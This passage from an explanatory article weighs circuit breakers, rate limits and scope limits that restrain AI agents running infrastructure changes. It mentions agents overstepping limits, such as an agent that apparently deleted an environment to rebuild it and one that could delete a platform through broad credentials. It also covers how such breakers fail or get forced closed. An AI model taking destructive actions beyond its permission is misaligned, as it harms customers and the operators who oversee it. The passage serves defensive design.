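A breaker that stops an agent from making too many wrong changes can also stop it in a real emergency that needs many changes. If a data centre fails and an agent has to move 200 pods to another one, a limit of ten changes an hour stops it after ten moves, even though all of them were right. Microsoft warns of two related problems with breakers between services. A breaker can stay open after the fault has gone, and a single breaker for several independent parts can block the healthy ones along with the faulty one.

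The same choice arises with agents. If one breaker covers the whole shop, two failed restarts of the checkout also prevent the agent from clearing a full disk elsewhere. If each fault has its own breaker, the agent may get a new allowance of attempts whenever it changes its diagnosis. Using one breaker per affected service avoids both problems, because a failed checkout repair counts only against the checkout, whether the agent blames the network or the disk.

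Stopping an agent halfway can also do harm. If Kiro did delete an environment to rebuild it, a breaker that opened between the two steps would have left customers without service until an engineer completed the rebuild. A gateway could treat the two steps as one change and block it at the start, but it would need information about the second step before the first one ran.

Letting an administrator force a breaker closed would handle some of these cases. The agent must not have access to that control, and tired engineers may use it as readily as they approve other requests. Raising the limit only for changes that are easy to undo would let an agent move the 200 pods without letting it delete 200 disks.

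At the shop's figures of $1,000 for each wait and $500,000 for a deleted order history, a breaker pays for itself if it prevents at least one deletion in roughly every 500 times it opens. The true cost of each wait is lower, because an agent that has failed twice might not have repaired the fault in those ten minutes anyway.

Scope limits have drawbacks even when no one makes a mistake. A narrow role can block the right repair, as AWS's list of permitted operations did in Takayama's firewall test. Separation also takes work to maintain. Grigorev told Rootly that he would use separate AWS accounts for development and production if he had a team for each service, but that this was too much overhead for one person. He also decided against Atlantis, which would have made him approve his own Terraform changes in a separate system. Instead, he gave the new site its own Terraform project in the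 same account. An agent that unpacked the wrong state file could still delete the course platform if its credentials covered both projects, so he relies on deletion protection, backups and running the commands himself.
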